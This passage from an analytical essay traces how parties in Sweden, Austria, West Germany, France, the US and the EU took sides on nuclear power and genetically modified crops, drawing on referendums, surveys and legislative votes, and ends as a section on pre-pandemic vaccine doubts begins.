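| Social Democrats | +10 | +18 | +28 | +10 | +22 |
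| Centre | −70 | −72 | −68 | −54 | −42 |
| Liberals | −9 | −2 | +24 | −5 | +22 |
| Conservatives | −5 | +30 | +57 | +39 | +64 |
| Greens | – | – | – | −68 | −49 |
| All voters | −17 | −5 | +9 | −1 | +12 |

Fälldin's government broke up over nuclear power in October 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident the following March, the Social Democrats stopped opposing a referendum. Folkkampanjen, the Swedish antinuclear campaign, attributes this change to the general election due that September. The decision did keep the issue out of the election, where it could have hurt the party again.

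Sweden's referendum of March 1980 offered three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. The country had six finished reactors and six under construction. The Conservatives backed the first option, which was to complete all twelve and close them at the end of their working lives. The second, from the Social Democrats and Liberals, added energy conservation and public ownership of major power plants to this plan. The Conservatives could not accept public ownership, and the separate ballot let the Social Democrats avoid campaigning alongside them. The Centre and the Communists backed the third option, which was to stop construction and close the existing reactors within ten years. Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* reports that the options won 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% of the vote, respectively, and that 3.3% of ballots were blank.

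Observers disagreed about who had won. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* added the first two options together and reported a clear 58% majority for nuclear power. *Summary of the Swedish Nuclear Power Referendum* (Abrahamson and Johansson, 1980) called such reports erroneous, arguing that the vote meant Sweden would have no nuclear plants within about 25 years. Both readings fit the ballot, which let the Social Democrats promise to complete the nuclear programme and to end it. The vote did not stop party leaders from seeking an advantage. The CIA memo *Sweden* (April 1980) predicted that the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, would use nuclear power to divide the governing coalition.

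### Austria

Austria's nuclear programme began as a joint project of its two large parties, the social democratic Socialist Party (SPÖ) and the conservative People's Party (ÖVP). In the early 1970s more than half the people living near the first plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, favoured it, and over 30% were indifferent. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, writes that the protests were almost entirely conservative until the mid-1970s. The main participants were the World League for the Protection of Life and conservationists who considered themselves unpolitical. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, the leading regional newspaper supported a campaign against a planned Swiss reactor just across the border, and about 20,000 people joined a demonstration.

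Left-wing groups joined later, first in a dispute over a second Austrian plant and then in larger numbers after the occupation at Wyhl in West Germany in 1975. They had to put aside strong reservations about the conservationists to work with them. In *The unique features about Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, the activist group PLAGE writes with pride that the movement refused to divide into left and right. Bayer's history largely supports this, although left-wing and conservative opponents worked mostly through separate organisations in the referendum campaign.

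Bruno Kreisky, the SPÖ chancellor, did not want his party to take sole responsibility for opening Zwentendorf, so he made ÖVP support a condition. In the summer of 1978 the ÖVP leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks with him. Taus was trying to repeat the Swedish opposition's success of 1976, when the nuclear issue helped bring down a Social Democratic government. Kreisky then called a referendum. Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the national museum of contemporary history, says that the ÖVP became an antinuclear party overnight. Bayer gives a more qualified account, in which the ÖVP still approved of nuclear power in principle but insisted that safety questions came first and were unresolved. It advised its supporters to vote according to their conscience, and among its leaders only Taus clearly called for a no vote.

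Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave ÖVP supporters a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes the campaign as indirectly a confrontation between government and opposition, with both the trade unions and the employers' associations on the government's side. Polls had predicted a comfortable yes, but 50.5% voted no on 5 November 1978. NZPA-Reuter's *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* put the margin at 29,469 votes, which fewer than 15,000 people could have reversed by switching their votes.

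The regional results are consistent with the influence of both local history and party. Vorarlberg voted no by 84.4% and Tyrol by 65.8%, while Vienna voted yes by 55.4%. Farming areas tended to vote no and industrial centres yes. Turnout was 64.1%, and many people in areas where the ÖVP dominated did not vote. Bayer infers that the ÖVP's failure to call for a yes was decisive, because most of its pro-nuclear voters had no party line to follow. But the margin was so small that almost any factor could have been decisive, including the campaign in Vorarlberg that began before either party had changed its position.

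The ÖVP gained little from its victory. Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December, which kept the issue out of the 1979 election, and Kreisky won the best result in his party's post-war history. Public opinion then moved towards opening Zwentendorf. The unions led a fairly successful petition for the plant in 1980, and in 1985 the SPÖ tried and failed to arrange a second referendum. Rejection of nuclear power became common ground only after Chernobyl. Müller argues in *Austria* that the parties changed position several times in response to public opinion, giving up policies they preferred in order to gain votes or office. Bayer thinks that the parties shaped public opinion more than the movement did. The two views are compatible if Taus expected opposition to Zwentendorf to be popular and then made it more popular by opposing the plant himself.

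### West Germany

The West German Social Democrats (SPD) were early enthusiasts of nuclear power. Their congress adopted a plan for its peaceful use in 1956, and their Godesberg programme of 1959 opened with the hope that the atom could bring prosperity to everyone. They led the federal government from 1969 to 1982 and, under Helmut Schmidt, defended its reactor programme against growing dissent within the party.

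The protest that made nuclear power a national issue took place in a conservative region. The Christian Democrats (CDU), who governed the state of Baden-Württemberg, wanted a reactor at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine near the vineyards of the Kaiserstuhl hills. Local farmers and winegrowers, many of them CDU voters, feared that vapour from the cooling towers would shade their vines. In February 1975 they occupied the site with students and protesters from the French side of the river. According to Bayer, more than 28,000 people took part. The utility never built the plant. Many of the winegrowers were worried about their harvest rather than a meltdown, and the CDU did not join their opposition. The party increased its share of the vote in the state election the following year.

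The Greens, who founded a national party in 1980, also included conservatives at first. One of the best-known was Herbert Gruhl, who had left the CDU in 1978 and written a bestseller about the plundering of the planet. He and his allies soon left the party after losing the struggle over its direction. By the time the Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983, they were clearly a party of the left.

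After losing federal office in 1982, the SPD had no reactor programme to defend, and it faced a rival for its younger voters. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak) dates the party's turn against nuclear power to 1984, when it opposed a plant for reprocessing spent fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. After Chernobyl, the SPD government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license the Kalkar breeder reactor, and the party's federal congress in 1986 called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Voters had become sceptical well before this. In the 1978 Eurobarometer survey, the share of West Germans who thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable was 11 percentage points larger than the share who thought it worthwhile. By 1987 the difference was 19 points. The SPD was therefore following opinion to some extent, although these figures do not show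 what its own voters thought.

### France

French protesters were a model for the Germans in the early 1970s, and Koopmans and Duyvendak say that France had the most active antinuclear movement in Europe in the late 1970s. But a large part of the French left supported reactors. A Communist minister had nationalised the electricity industry in 1946, and the CGT, the union federation closest to the Communist Party, was the strongest union in the resulting state company, Électricité de France. The party and the CGT saw reactors as a source of skilled jobs in a public enterprise and a way to reduce dependence on foreign oil. The CFDT, a rival federation closer to the Socialists, criticised the nuclear programme.

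The Socialists tried to appeal to both camps. In the 1981 presidential campaign, François Mitterrand promised to build no reactors beyond those under construction until an informed public could decide by referendum. An ecologist candidate won nearly 4% in the first round, enough to matter in a close contest. After winning, Mitterrand cancelled an unpopular plant at Plogoff in Brittany. But his government, which included Communist ministers, held no referendum, and in October 1981 the National Assembly approved a slightly reduced programme.

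The French anti-nuclear movement shrank to almost nothing, and all the large French parties still supported nuclear power after Chernobyl. In 1978, French people who thought the risks unacceptable outnumbered those who thought nuclear power worthwhile by 2 percentage points, but by 1987 they were 3 points behind. After Chernobyl, the authorities in Kehl, West Germany, kept children off the grass and local lettuces were left unharvested, while those in Strasbourg, just across the bridge, declared very similar lettuces harmless.

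### Institutions and timing

Political scientists have mostly used these countries to explain why some governments completed their reactors and others did not. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and argued that a protest movement's tactics and success depend on how open the political system is to new demands and how well the state can carry out its policies. A system is more open if it has more parties, a legislature that can act independently of the executive, and easy access to decisions for new groups. On this account, French opponents took to the streets because they had little access to decisions, and failed because the state was strong. West German opponents also had little access to the federal government, but could delay construction through the courts and state governments.

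Institutions help to explain which parties could benefit from the issue. Sweden's five-party parliament had room for a Centre Party that disagreed with both the Social Democrats and the Conservatives, whereas American opponents of reactors had to work through one of two large parties. But institutions do not explain why the Centre took up the issue and the Liberals did not. Austria also fits the institutional explanation poorly. Bayer judges it a closed system by Kitschelt's criteria, yet opponents of nuclear power there were able to stop a finished reactor because the two large parties fell out with each other.

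James Jasper put more weight on timing and individuals. His dissertation, *The politics of nuclear energy in France, Sweden, and the United States*, observes that the three countries' policies were virtually identical until the oil crisis of 1973–74 but differed sharply by the end of the decade. Their institutions had been different all along, so institutions alone cannot explain why policies diverged when they did. Jasper thought the antinuclear movements had little effect in any of the three countries, and attributed the divergence to conflicts within the state. *Nuclear Politics* (Jasper 1990) therefore adds cultural meanings and individual biographies to the structural factors. A defender of Kitschelt could reply that institutions matter most once a conflict has started, and the oil crisis started one everywhere. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared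 18 industrial countries before Chernobyl and found that public opinion, institutions and conflict among elites all helped to determine the movements' effect on nuclear programmes.

A party's position also depended heavily on whether it was in power. The Centre Party, the ÖVP and the SPD were all out of national office when they turned against reactors. Fälldin started up a reactor after he became prime minister, and Mitterrand continued the French programme after he became president. A party in government has to find electricity and defend money already spent, while its opponents can ask whether the reactors are safe. If the Swedish Social Democrats had been in opposition in 1973, they might have made the argument that the Centre used against them. But being out of office was not enough to turn a party against reactors. The CDU was in federal opposition from 1969 to 1982 and did not adopt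 the winegrowers' cause, probably because it had close ties to industry and governed the state that wanted the reactor.

The nuclear plants that governments built may also have influenced public opinion. The table gives Koopmans and Duyvendak's figures for seven countries. The two middle columns show the percentage who thought the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who thought nuclear power worthwhile.

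| Country | 1978 | 1987 | Share of nuclear capacity planned in 1974 that existed by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |

In 1978 the French and Belgians were more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and Italians, yet their governments built everything they had planned and more. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion followed policy, because people stopped regarding reactors as a problem when they saw no chance of stopping them. This explanation fits France well but Italy less well, since Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, before the government closed the reactors. Chernobyl also happened between the two surveys they compare, and seven countries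 are too few to separate its effect from that of national policy.

### Later opposition on the green left

By the late 1980s, opposition to nuclear power was established on the green left in much of Western Europe, regardless of who had started it. This is a serious objection to the view that the people who speak early about a risk determine which political side takes it up. If causes gradually move to the side whose values they fit, Fälldin and Taus were temporary exceptions who help little in explaining the political divide of 1990.

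Zetterberg (1980), in *The Swedish Public and Nuclear Energy*, attributed the dispute over nuclear power to changing values. In his account, Sweden chose nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, when most people valued order, ambition and efficiency, and began to dispute it in the 1970s, when more people valued inner growth and quality of life. Similar changes were under way across the West, which would explain why the dispute broke out in so many countries at once. He drew on Sifo surveys, some paid for by a pro-nuclear industry group and others by an antinuclear weekly. His earliest firm figures on values date from 1976, so the earlier part of the trend is an estimate.

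Zetterberg's theory explains when opposition grew better than it explains which parties' supporters were most opposed. Petersson found that the Swedish Communists were gaining young graduates in teaching, social work and the media, the kind of people one would expect to hold the new values. Yet in 1976 opponents of nuclear power outnumbered those in favour by 30 points among Communist supporters and by 70 points among supporters of the rural Centre Party. In 1979 Communist supporters only partly caught up. Rural conservatives' own values, such as attachment to the land and distrust of distant authorities, also gave them reason to oppose reactors.

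The countries also influenced one another, so their similar outcomes are not independent evidence that values produced them. Campaigners across Europe used the same smiling sun and slogan, the occupation at Wyhl brought the Austrian left into the movement, and Taus copied the Swedish opposition. Once the German Greens had become a party of the left, other green parties had an example to follow, and conservatives who feared reactors had fewer allies.

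Values and interests still appear to have limited the positions parties took. No party closely allied with big business made opposition to reactors a lasting part of its identity, and the ÖVP, which came nearest, still approved of nuclear power in principle. Swedish Conservative supporters, almost evenly divided in 1976, favoured nuclear power by 64 points in 1989. But parties between the business-minded right and the green left had considerable freedom to choose a side, and one that chose early could keep its position for a long time. In 1989, sixteen years after the Centre Party turned against nuclear power, its supporters still opposed it by 42 points, and only the Greens' supporters were more hostile.

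## Genetically modified crops, 1973–2016

Scientists genetically modify a crop by changing its DNA directly in the laboratory, often inserting a gene from another species, rather than by crossing plants and selecting among their offspring. Most modified crops on the market carry genes that let them survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. Republican voters shared the left's fear of these crops, but American commentators have often treated it as the left's counterpart to Republican doubts about climate change. In Europe, governments of the left and the right banned the crops.

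### From the laboratory to the field

Scientists were the first to raise the alarm about genetic engineering. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two biochemists in California, showed how to splice DNA from another organism into bacteria, which then copied it. Some of their colleagues feared that such bacteria could escape and spread disease. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked researchers to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued rules based on this approach in June 1976.

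The question became political that same summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a Democrat who had feuded with the university for years, called public hearings. The Harvard biologists Ruth Hubbard and George Wald opposed the laboratory, as did Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists. The city council called for a three-month halt and handed the question to a board of residents. Early in 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones, and the council agreed. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a national commission to regulate such research, but university scientists lobbied against new laws and Congress passed none.

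Democrats spoke early about the risks of genetic modification, but this did not make the issue theirs. Two developments weakened the link between speaking early and owning the issue. First, the 1976 dispute was about germs in laboratories, and it faded as the experiments continued without causing harm, long before modified food went on sale. Second, the research became an industry, with many of its firms around Boston and San Francisco, so Democratic politicians soon had employers and universities to defend.

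The activist Jeremy Rifkin continued the opposition in the 1980s, and his lawsuits helped delay the first authorised outdoor test of genetically modified bacteria until 1987. In 1983 Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, held hearings on releasing modified organisms. His father, a senator, had wanted the government to build nuclear reactors. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate genetically modified products under existing laws.

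In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy on genetically modified food, which he presented as relief from needless regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would treat food from modified plants like any other food. Companies could sell it without prior approval except in special cases, such as when they had added an unfamiliar substance, and would have to label it only if it differed materially from the ordinary version. The policy still governed modified food two decades later, when *Vermont Legislature Passes GMO Labeling Bill* (2014), by the law firm Keller and Heckman, cited the FDA's view of modified ingredients as the reason federal law required no labels.

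Bill Clinton's administration kept the Republican policy. The FDA cleared the first modified tomato in 1994, farmers began planting modified soybeans and corn on a large scale in 1996, and Clinton's trade officials pressed Europe to import them. Scientists and clergy from several faiths sued the FDA over the 1992 policy and lost in 2000. A few Democrats in Congress, including Dennis Kucinich of Ohio and Barbara Boxer of California, proposed mandatory labels on modified foods, even though the president from their own party was promoting the crops.

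### The labelling votes

Campaigners turned to the states, and in 2012 they put Proposition 37, which would have required labels on modified food, on the California ballot. Opponents spent about $46 million and supporters about $9 million. The California Environmental Law & Policy Center attributed the heavy spending partly to California's influence, since other states might copy the law and food companies might change their products nationwide. *Ballot Initiative on Genetically Engineered Food Labeling Defeated* (Zuhn, 2012) lists the seed and chemical companies Monsanto, DuPont, Dow, Bayer, BASF and Syngenta among the opposing donors. The state's Democratic and Green parties supported the measure, and its Republican Party opposed it. One poll in September found more than 60% of voters in favour, but support had dropped below half by late October. The measure failed, with 48.6% for and 51.4%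 against, according to the official summary, *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012).

Voters in Washington state rejected a similar measure in 2013 by about 51% to 49%. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if neighbouring states did the same. Maine's legislature passed its bill almost unanimously, and the Republican governor, Paul LePage, signed it. Vermont then became the first state to require labels regardless of what other states did, according to Food Safety News' *Vermont Legislature Approves GMO Labeling Bill*.

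Democrats led the effort to require GMO labels in Vermont. LegiScan's *VT H0112* lists 48 Democrats among the bill's 50 sponsors. The House first passed the bill 99 to 42 in 2013 and accepted the Senate's version 114 to 30 in April 2014. Vermont Public's *GMO Labeling Bill To Become Law* (2014) reports that opponents in the House often agreed that people had a right to know what they were eating but expected food companies to sue. Norm McAllister, a Republican who had been a dairy farmer, was one of the two senators who voted no. He said that he had used modified products for years without trouble and that some supporters had misled the public about health, according to Vermont Public's *Vermont On Course To Be First To Require GMO Labels* (2014).

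From July 2016, the law required most genetically modified food sold in shops to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering". Vote Smart's *Requires Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food* lists exemptions for alcohol, restaurant meals, and food from animals that were not themselves modified. Milk from cows fed on modified corn therefore needed no label, which mattered because dairy was a major industry in the state.

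Food companies asked Congress to override Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, and G. K. Butterfield, a North Carolina Democrat, wrote a House bill to stop states from requiring such labels. The agriculture committee approved it by voice vote, without a recorded count (Hillman, *House Passes H.R. 1599, the Safe and Accurate Food Labeling Act*, 2015). The full House passed the bill in July 2015, divided much more clearly by party. In March 2016, the Senate's version won only 48 of the 60 votes it needed (Vermont Public, *Attempt To Overturn Vermont's GMO Labeling Law Falls Short In U.S. Senate*, 2016).

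Senators Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then negotiated a compromise. Companies would have to disclose modified ingredients but could do so through a code that shoppers scanned with a phone, and states could no longer set their own disclosure rules. Agri-Pulse's *GM labeling compromise wins Senate OK* (2016) reports that, according to Stabenow, enough Democrats would support the bill only if it made some form of disclosure compulsory. President Obama signed the bill in July 2016.

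The table shows how each party's legislators voted. The Vermont figures come from LegiScan's *Roll Call*, which counts members of the small Progressive Party as Democrats. The congressional figures come from ProPublica's *House Vote 462*, ProPublica's *Senate Vote 123* and Agri-Pulse's *Historic GMO labeling compromise clears Congress* (2016).

| Vote | Effect of a yes vote | Republicans (yes–no) | Democrats (yes–no) |
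|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont Senate, April 2014 | Require labels | 5–2 | 21–0 |
| US House, July 2015 | Forbid state labelling laws | 230–12 | 45–138 |
| US Senate, July 2016 | Require disclosure, override state laws | 42–7 | 21–21 |
| US House, July 2016 | Require disclosure, override state laws | 205–36 | 101–81 |

In 2015, 95% of voting House Republicans supported a bill to bar states from requiring labels on genetically modified food, while 75% of voting Democrats opposed it. A year later, most Republicans and just over half of House Democrats voted for a compromise bill. The Senate's two independents, who usually sided with the Democrats, voted against it.

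### What the public believed

Pew Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,480 adults between 10 May and 6 June 2016, after the Senate had rejected the first bill and before it passed the second. Since many people had given modified food little thought, the interviewers first let them say they were unsure, and 26% did. The interviewers then asked the unsure which way they leaned. Including these leanings, 48% thought modified food was neither better nor worse for health than other food, 39% thought it was worse and 10% thought it was better.

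Among Republicans, 39% thought genetically modified food was worse for health, as did 40% of Democrats. A survey of this size could miss a difference of a few points but is very unlikely to miss one as large as the partisan divide over climate change. Age mattered much more than party. Among adults under 30, 48% thought modified food was worse for health, compared with 29% of those 65 and over.

Republicans and Democrats could hold the same views on average even if those who follow the issue were divided by party, and Zaller's theory predicts that a division would appear among these people first. Half of those who had heard a lot about modified food thought it was worse for health, compared with a fifth of those who had heard nothing. But the same share of Republicans and Democrats, 16%, cared a great deal about the issue, and three-quarters of all who cared that much thought the food was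 worse for health. A large party gap among them is therefore unlikely, although the Republicans and Democrats in this group could still differ somewhat in their beliefs.

The General Social Survey had shown a similar result in 2006. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally likely to refuse modified food, and Khan's *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?* found that moderates were no different. The shares who would eat it but preferred to avoid it were also close, at 55% of liberals, 53% of moderates and 52% of conservatives.

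Dan Kahan reached the same conclusion with a different method. He asked people to rate many risks on a common scale and compared the ratings with their politics and cultural outlook. In posts for the Cultural Cognition Project (2013), which he led at Yale, he reported that hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians hardly differed over modified food. On the same scale, they differed greatly over climate change, guns and fracking (breaking rock with high-pressure fluid to extract gas or oil).

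Kahan also found that people who understood science better were somewhat less worried about modified food, whether they leaned left or right. But in another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he reported that understanding of science explained less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. He tried every personal characteristic he could think of, and together they explained only "the tiniest amount", so knowing a person's party, religion and education would have helped little in guessing their view of modified food.

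Kahan took this as a sign that most Americans had no real opinion on the subject. He cited a 2013 survey by William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University, in which 54% said they knew very little or nothing about genetically modified food and another 25% had never heard of it. Only 7% mentioned genetic modification when asked an open question about what they would like to see on food labels. In 2015 a survey from Oklahoma State University found that about 80% of Americans wanted compulsory labels on food containing DNA, which is present in nearly all food.

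If many answers are guesses, the surveys are weak evidence about what people would believe after a real partisan fight. Guesses blur differences between the parties and could hide one side's latent tendency to doubt the technology. The surveys are better evidence about whether either party owned the doubts at the time, because a party doesn't own a doubt if its supporters have no settled belief in the risk.

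### Campaigners, legislators and voters

The belief that doubt about genetically modified crops was left-wing had some basis. The pressure groups leaned left, Democrats sponsored the labelling bills, and the states where labelling did best were mostly Democratic. How strongly this evidence supports the belief depends on whether the belief is about campaigners, legislators or ordinary voters.

Among campaigners, the left largely deserved its reputation for opposing genetically modified crops. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed them, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Genetically Modified Food Labeling* (2015) counted a vote against Pompeo's bill as pro-environment. Yet one of the largest donors to the campaign for Proposition 37 was Joseph Mercola, a dietary supplement seller who later belonged to the health movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In 2013 the journalist Chris Mooney,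 quoted by NCSE, summarized the polls as showing that resistance might be strongest on the far left but that worry was common across the political spectrum.

Legislators were divided over who should make the rules and what shoppers were entitled to know, and less clearly over whether the food was dangerous. In *Rep. Chu Statement on Safe and Accurate Food Labeling Act of 2015* (2015), Judy Chu, a California Democrat, called what people eat "a matter of health and preference" that demanded transparency, an argument that did not depend on modified food being harmful. Republicans were more willing to argue about safety. *H.R. 1599* (2015), from Rep. McClintock's office, denied that there was any evidence of harm and called the labelling movement "Luddite". Some Democrats were less committed to labels than their votes against the bill suggest. The Hagstrom Report's *House passes Pompeo bill*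 (2015) records an amendment by Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, that would have required American companies to label products at home if they labelled them abroad. It won only 122 votes across both parties, so at least 16 of the 138 Democrats who opposed the bill did not vote for the amendment.

The California referendum gives the best evidence of a left-right division among ordinary people. *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite* (Bovay and Alston, 2016) compared the results precinct by precinct and found that support for Democrats and their platforms was the main predictor of a yes vote. Precinct results do not show how individuals voted, since Democrats and Republicans live in the same precincts, but the association was too strong to dismiss.

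In *Support for GMO Labeling a Left-Wing Phenomenon?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk argues convincingly that people on the left are more willing to regulate business, so they would be more likely to vote for labels even if both sides agreed about the risk. That fits both the partisan vote in 2012 and the equal shares of worried Republicans and Democrats in 2016. Voters may also have been following their parties, since each party in California had told its supporters how to vote.

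Proposition 37 did poorly even for a party-line measure. Nearly 7.9 million Californians voted for Obama that day and 6.1 million voted for labels, so at least 1.7 million Obama voters did not support them. Bovay and Alston projected the California pattern onto the other states and found that a similar measure would win a majority only in Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont and the District of Columbia, although Obama had carried 26 states.

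The left was therefore reputed to own doubts about modified food because of its campaigners and the Democratic bills, but measured concern was no higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Observers who treated the labelling votes as votes on safety missed this difference between reputation and opinion.

### Europe

In Europe, doubts about modified crops spread before farmers had planted them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after ministers had said for years that beef was safe. That November the first American cargoes of modified soybeans, mixed with ordinary ones, reached European ports, where Greenpeace protested. Europeans had come to distrust officials who vouched for their food because of mad cow disease, though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

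Greens and others on the left were the first to oppose genetic engineering, starting in the 1980s and especially in West Germany. Conservatives and farmers joined them instead of reacting against them. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against modified food and crops. Environmental groups organised it, and the populist tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* promoted it. In France the Confédération Paysanne, a left-wing union of small farmers, destroyed modified maize seed in January 1998. In Britain Tony Blair's Labour government favoured the technology, while the conservative *Daily Mail* campaigned against "Frankenstein food" and the Conservative opposition called for a delay in commercial planting.

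The European Union stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Parties of the left led four of these five governments, a share close to that in the EU as a whole, where they led 11 of 15. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and the moratorium ended in 2004.

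Right-wing governments then kept up the resistance. Nicolas Sarkozy's government banned the planting of a Monsanto maize in France in 2008. Germany's agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner of the conservative Christian Social Union, banned the same maize in 2009. Italy's agriculture minister, Luca Zaia of the nationalist Northern League, also opposed modified crops. Small farmers who sold regional produce at high prices had little use for seed that suited large farms, and nationalists could describe the crops as an American threat to national food.

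Hungary's nationalist right went furthest in opposing genetically modified crops. A government led by the Socialists had banned the Monsanto maize in 2005. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to pass a new constitution, whose article on health commits the country to agriculture free of genetically modified organisms. Fidesz opposed the left, but it kept the Socialists' policy and gave it constitutional protection.

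In 2015 the EU let each country opt out of growing modified crops it had approved. Seventeen did so for their whole territory. The table groups them by the party of the head of government in early October 2015 and counts economic liberals in Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands as right-wing. It leaves out Belgium and the United Kingdom, where only some regions opted out.

| Party leading the government | Opted out | Did not opt out |
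|---|---|---|
| Left | Austria, Croatia, France, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta | Czech Republic, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Centre | Luxembourg, Slovenia | Finland |
| Right | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Latvia, Netherlands, Poland | Estonia, Ireland, Portugal, Spain |

Seven of the 11 governments led by the left opted out, as did eight of the 12 led by the right. The comparison is imprecise because several governments were coalitions that included both sides, but it doesn't suggest that the left was more likely to ban the crops. The figures describe government policy, and governments gave up little by opting out where few farmers wanted the seed. All these countries could still import modified soybeans for animal feed.

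The parties' behaviour suggests that Europe's left and right were less divided over modified food than Kahan's contrast with America implies. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one across the EU, and no country had a majority in favour. A party that defended the crops would have pleased seed companies and scientists but risked annoying most voters, including its own. Opposition was still broad when the EU began to write separate rules for new genomic techniques, such as gene editing.

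Spain is the exception that best shows the effect of farmers' interests. Its farmers began growing modified maize in 1998 because the corn borer, an insect, was damaging their crops, and they continued under both conservative and Socialist governments. By 2015 Spain grew more than 90% of the EU's modified maize. Because farmers already profited from the crop, politicians of both parties had a reason to protect it, as was also true across most of the American Midwest.

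### Why neither American party took it up

American farmers had been planting genetically modified seed for 16 years by the time Californians voted on labeling food made from it. Pew Research Center reported in 2016 that more than 90% of the country's soybeans, corn, cotton and canola came from such seed. These farmers lived in states that elected senators from both parties, so a Democratic campaign against the crops would have set the party's coastal members against its Midwestern ones.

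The Senate vote of July 2016 shows this division. Nine of the ten Democratic senators from the Midwest voted for the compromise, which farm groups wanted, and seven of the eight from New England voted against it. The split closely followed where corn and soybeans are grown, so differences in values between Democrats in Minnesota and Massachusetts might explain some of it but hardly all. Republicans followed local interests too. Both of Alaska's Republican senators voted no, eight months after the FDA approved a modified salmon that would compete with the state's wild catch.

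The industries that might have financed a partisan fight also agreed on the federal bill. Agri-Pulse reported that food and farm interests across the country were united in supporting it, including the Organic Trade Association, whose members sell the main alternative to modified food. Consumer groups and some Democrats still objected. Representative Jim McGovern of Massachusetts called the labelling requirements inadequate (Congressional Record, 2016), but he was opposing a Democratic White House as well as Republicans.

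In Pew's survey, only 6% of respondents followed news about modified food very closely, and 65% followed it not too closely or not at all. Low attention cannot fully explain why modified food divided people so little. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan compared it with fracking, another new technology that most people knew little about. He found that fracking divided people according to their attitudes to environmental risk, while modified food hardly did. Fracking produces fossil fuel, so people could judge it by their existing views on climate change and the oil industry. Modified food was not tied to an existing party dispute in this way.

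The two parties' leaders did not divide along party lines over safety either. Every president from Reagan to Obama supported the technology. In the 2016 Democratic primary, Bernie Sanders defended Vermont's law, while Hillary Clinton had told a biotechnology convention in 2014 that she favoured seeds with a proven record. Democrats could therefore find prominent members of their party on both sides. Khan expected criticism of the anti-GM campaign by left-wing writers to be effective, because liberals would take it as a sign that opposition was not the liberal position.

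A simple explanation for the even split between left and right is that most people had not connected modified food with their values at all. Distrust of industry on the left and concern for purity on the right could also have produced it without any help from leaders. But it would be a coincidence for those motives to balance so exactly in 2006 and again ten years later, and Kahan found little sign that cultural outlook mattered in either direction.

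On the day Washington state voted in 2013, Kahan predicted that the food industry would buy a federal law that required a meaningless label and overrode the states. He thought the industry wanted to avoid the cost of fighting referendums and, more importantly, to prevent one of them from starting a cultural conflict over modified food. Less than three years later, Congress passed a law much like the one he described. The first motive is well documented, since the companies complained openly about the cost of different rules in different states. There is less evidence for the second, but the law did end the state contests that had given the parties a chance to take opposite sides.

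## Vaccines before the pandemic, 1998–2019

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, doubts about vaccines in the United States, like doubts about modified food, had a left-wing reputation but hardly any partisan following. Politicians and celebrities questioned vaccines far more often than they questioned modified food, and several of these politicians were Republicans. Even so, few people in either party came to believe that vaccines were dangerous. By 2014, though, Republicans and Democrats had begun to differ over whether the law should require vaccination.

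### Campaigners and enclaves

The modern controversy began in Britain in February 1998, when *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a paper by the surgeon Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues that described 12 children and suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Larger studies found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. Pew Research Center's *Public opinion about childhood vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella* cites the journalist Seth Mnookin, who argues that news coverage and the 12-year wait for a retraction helped spread fear of the vaccine.

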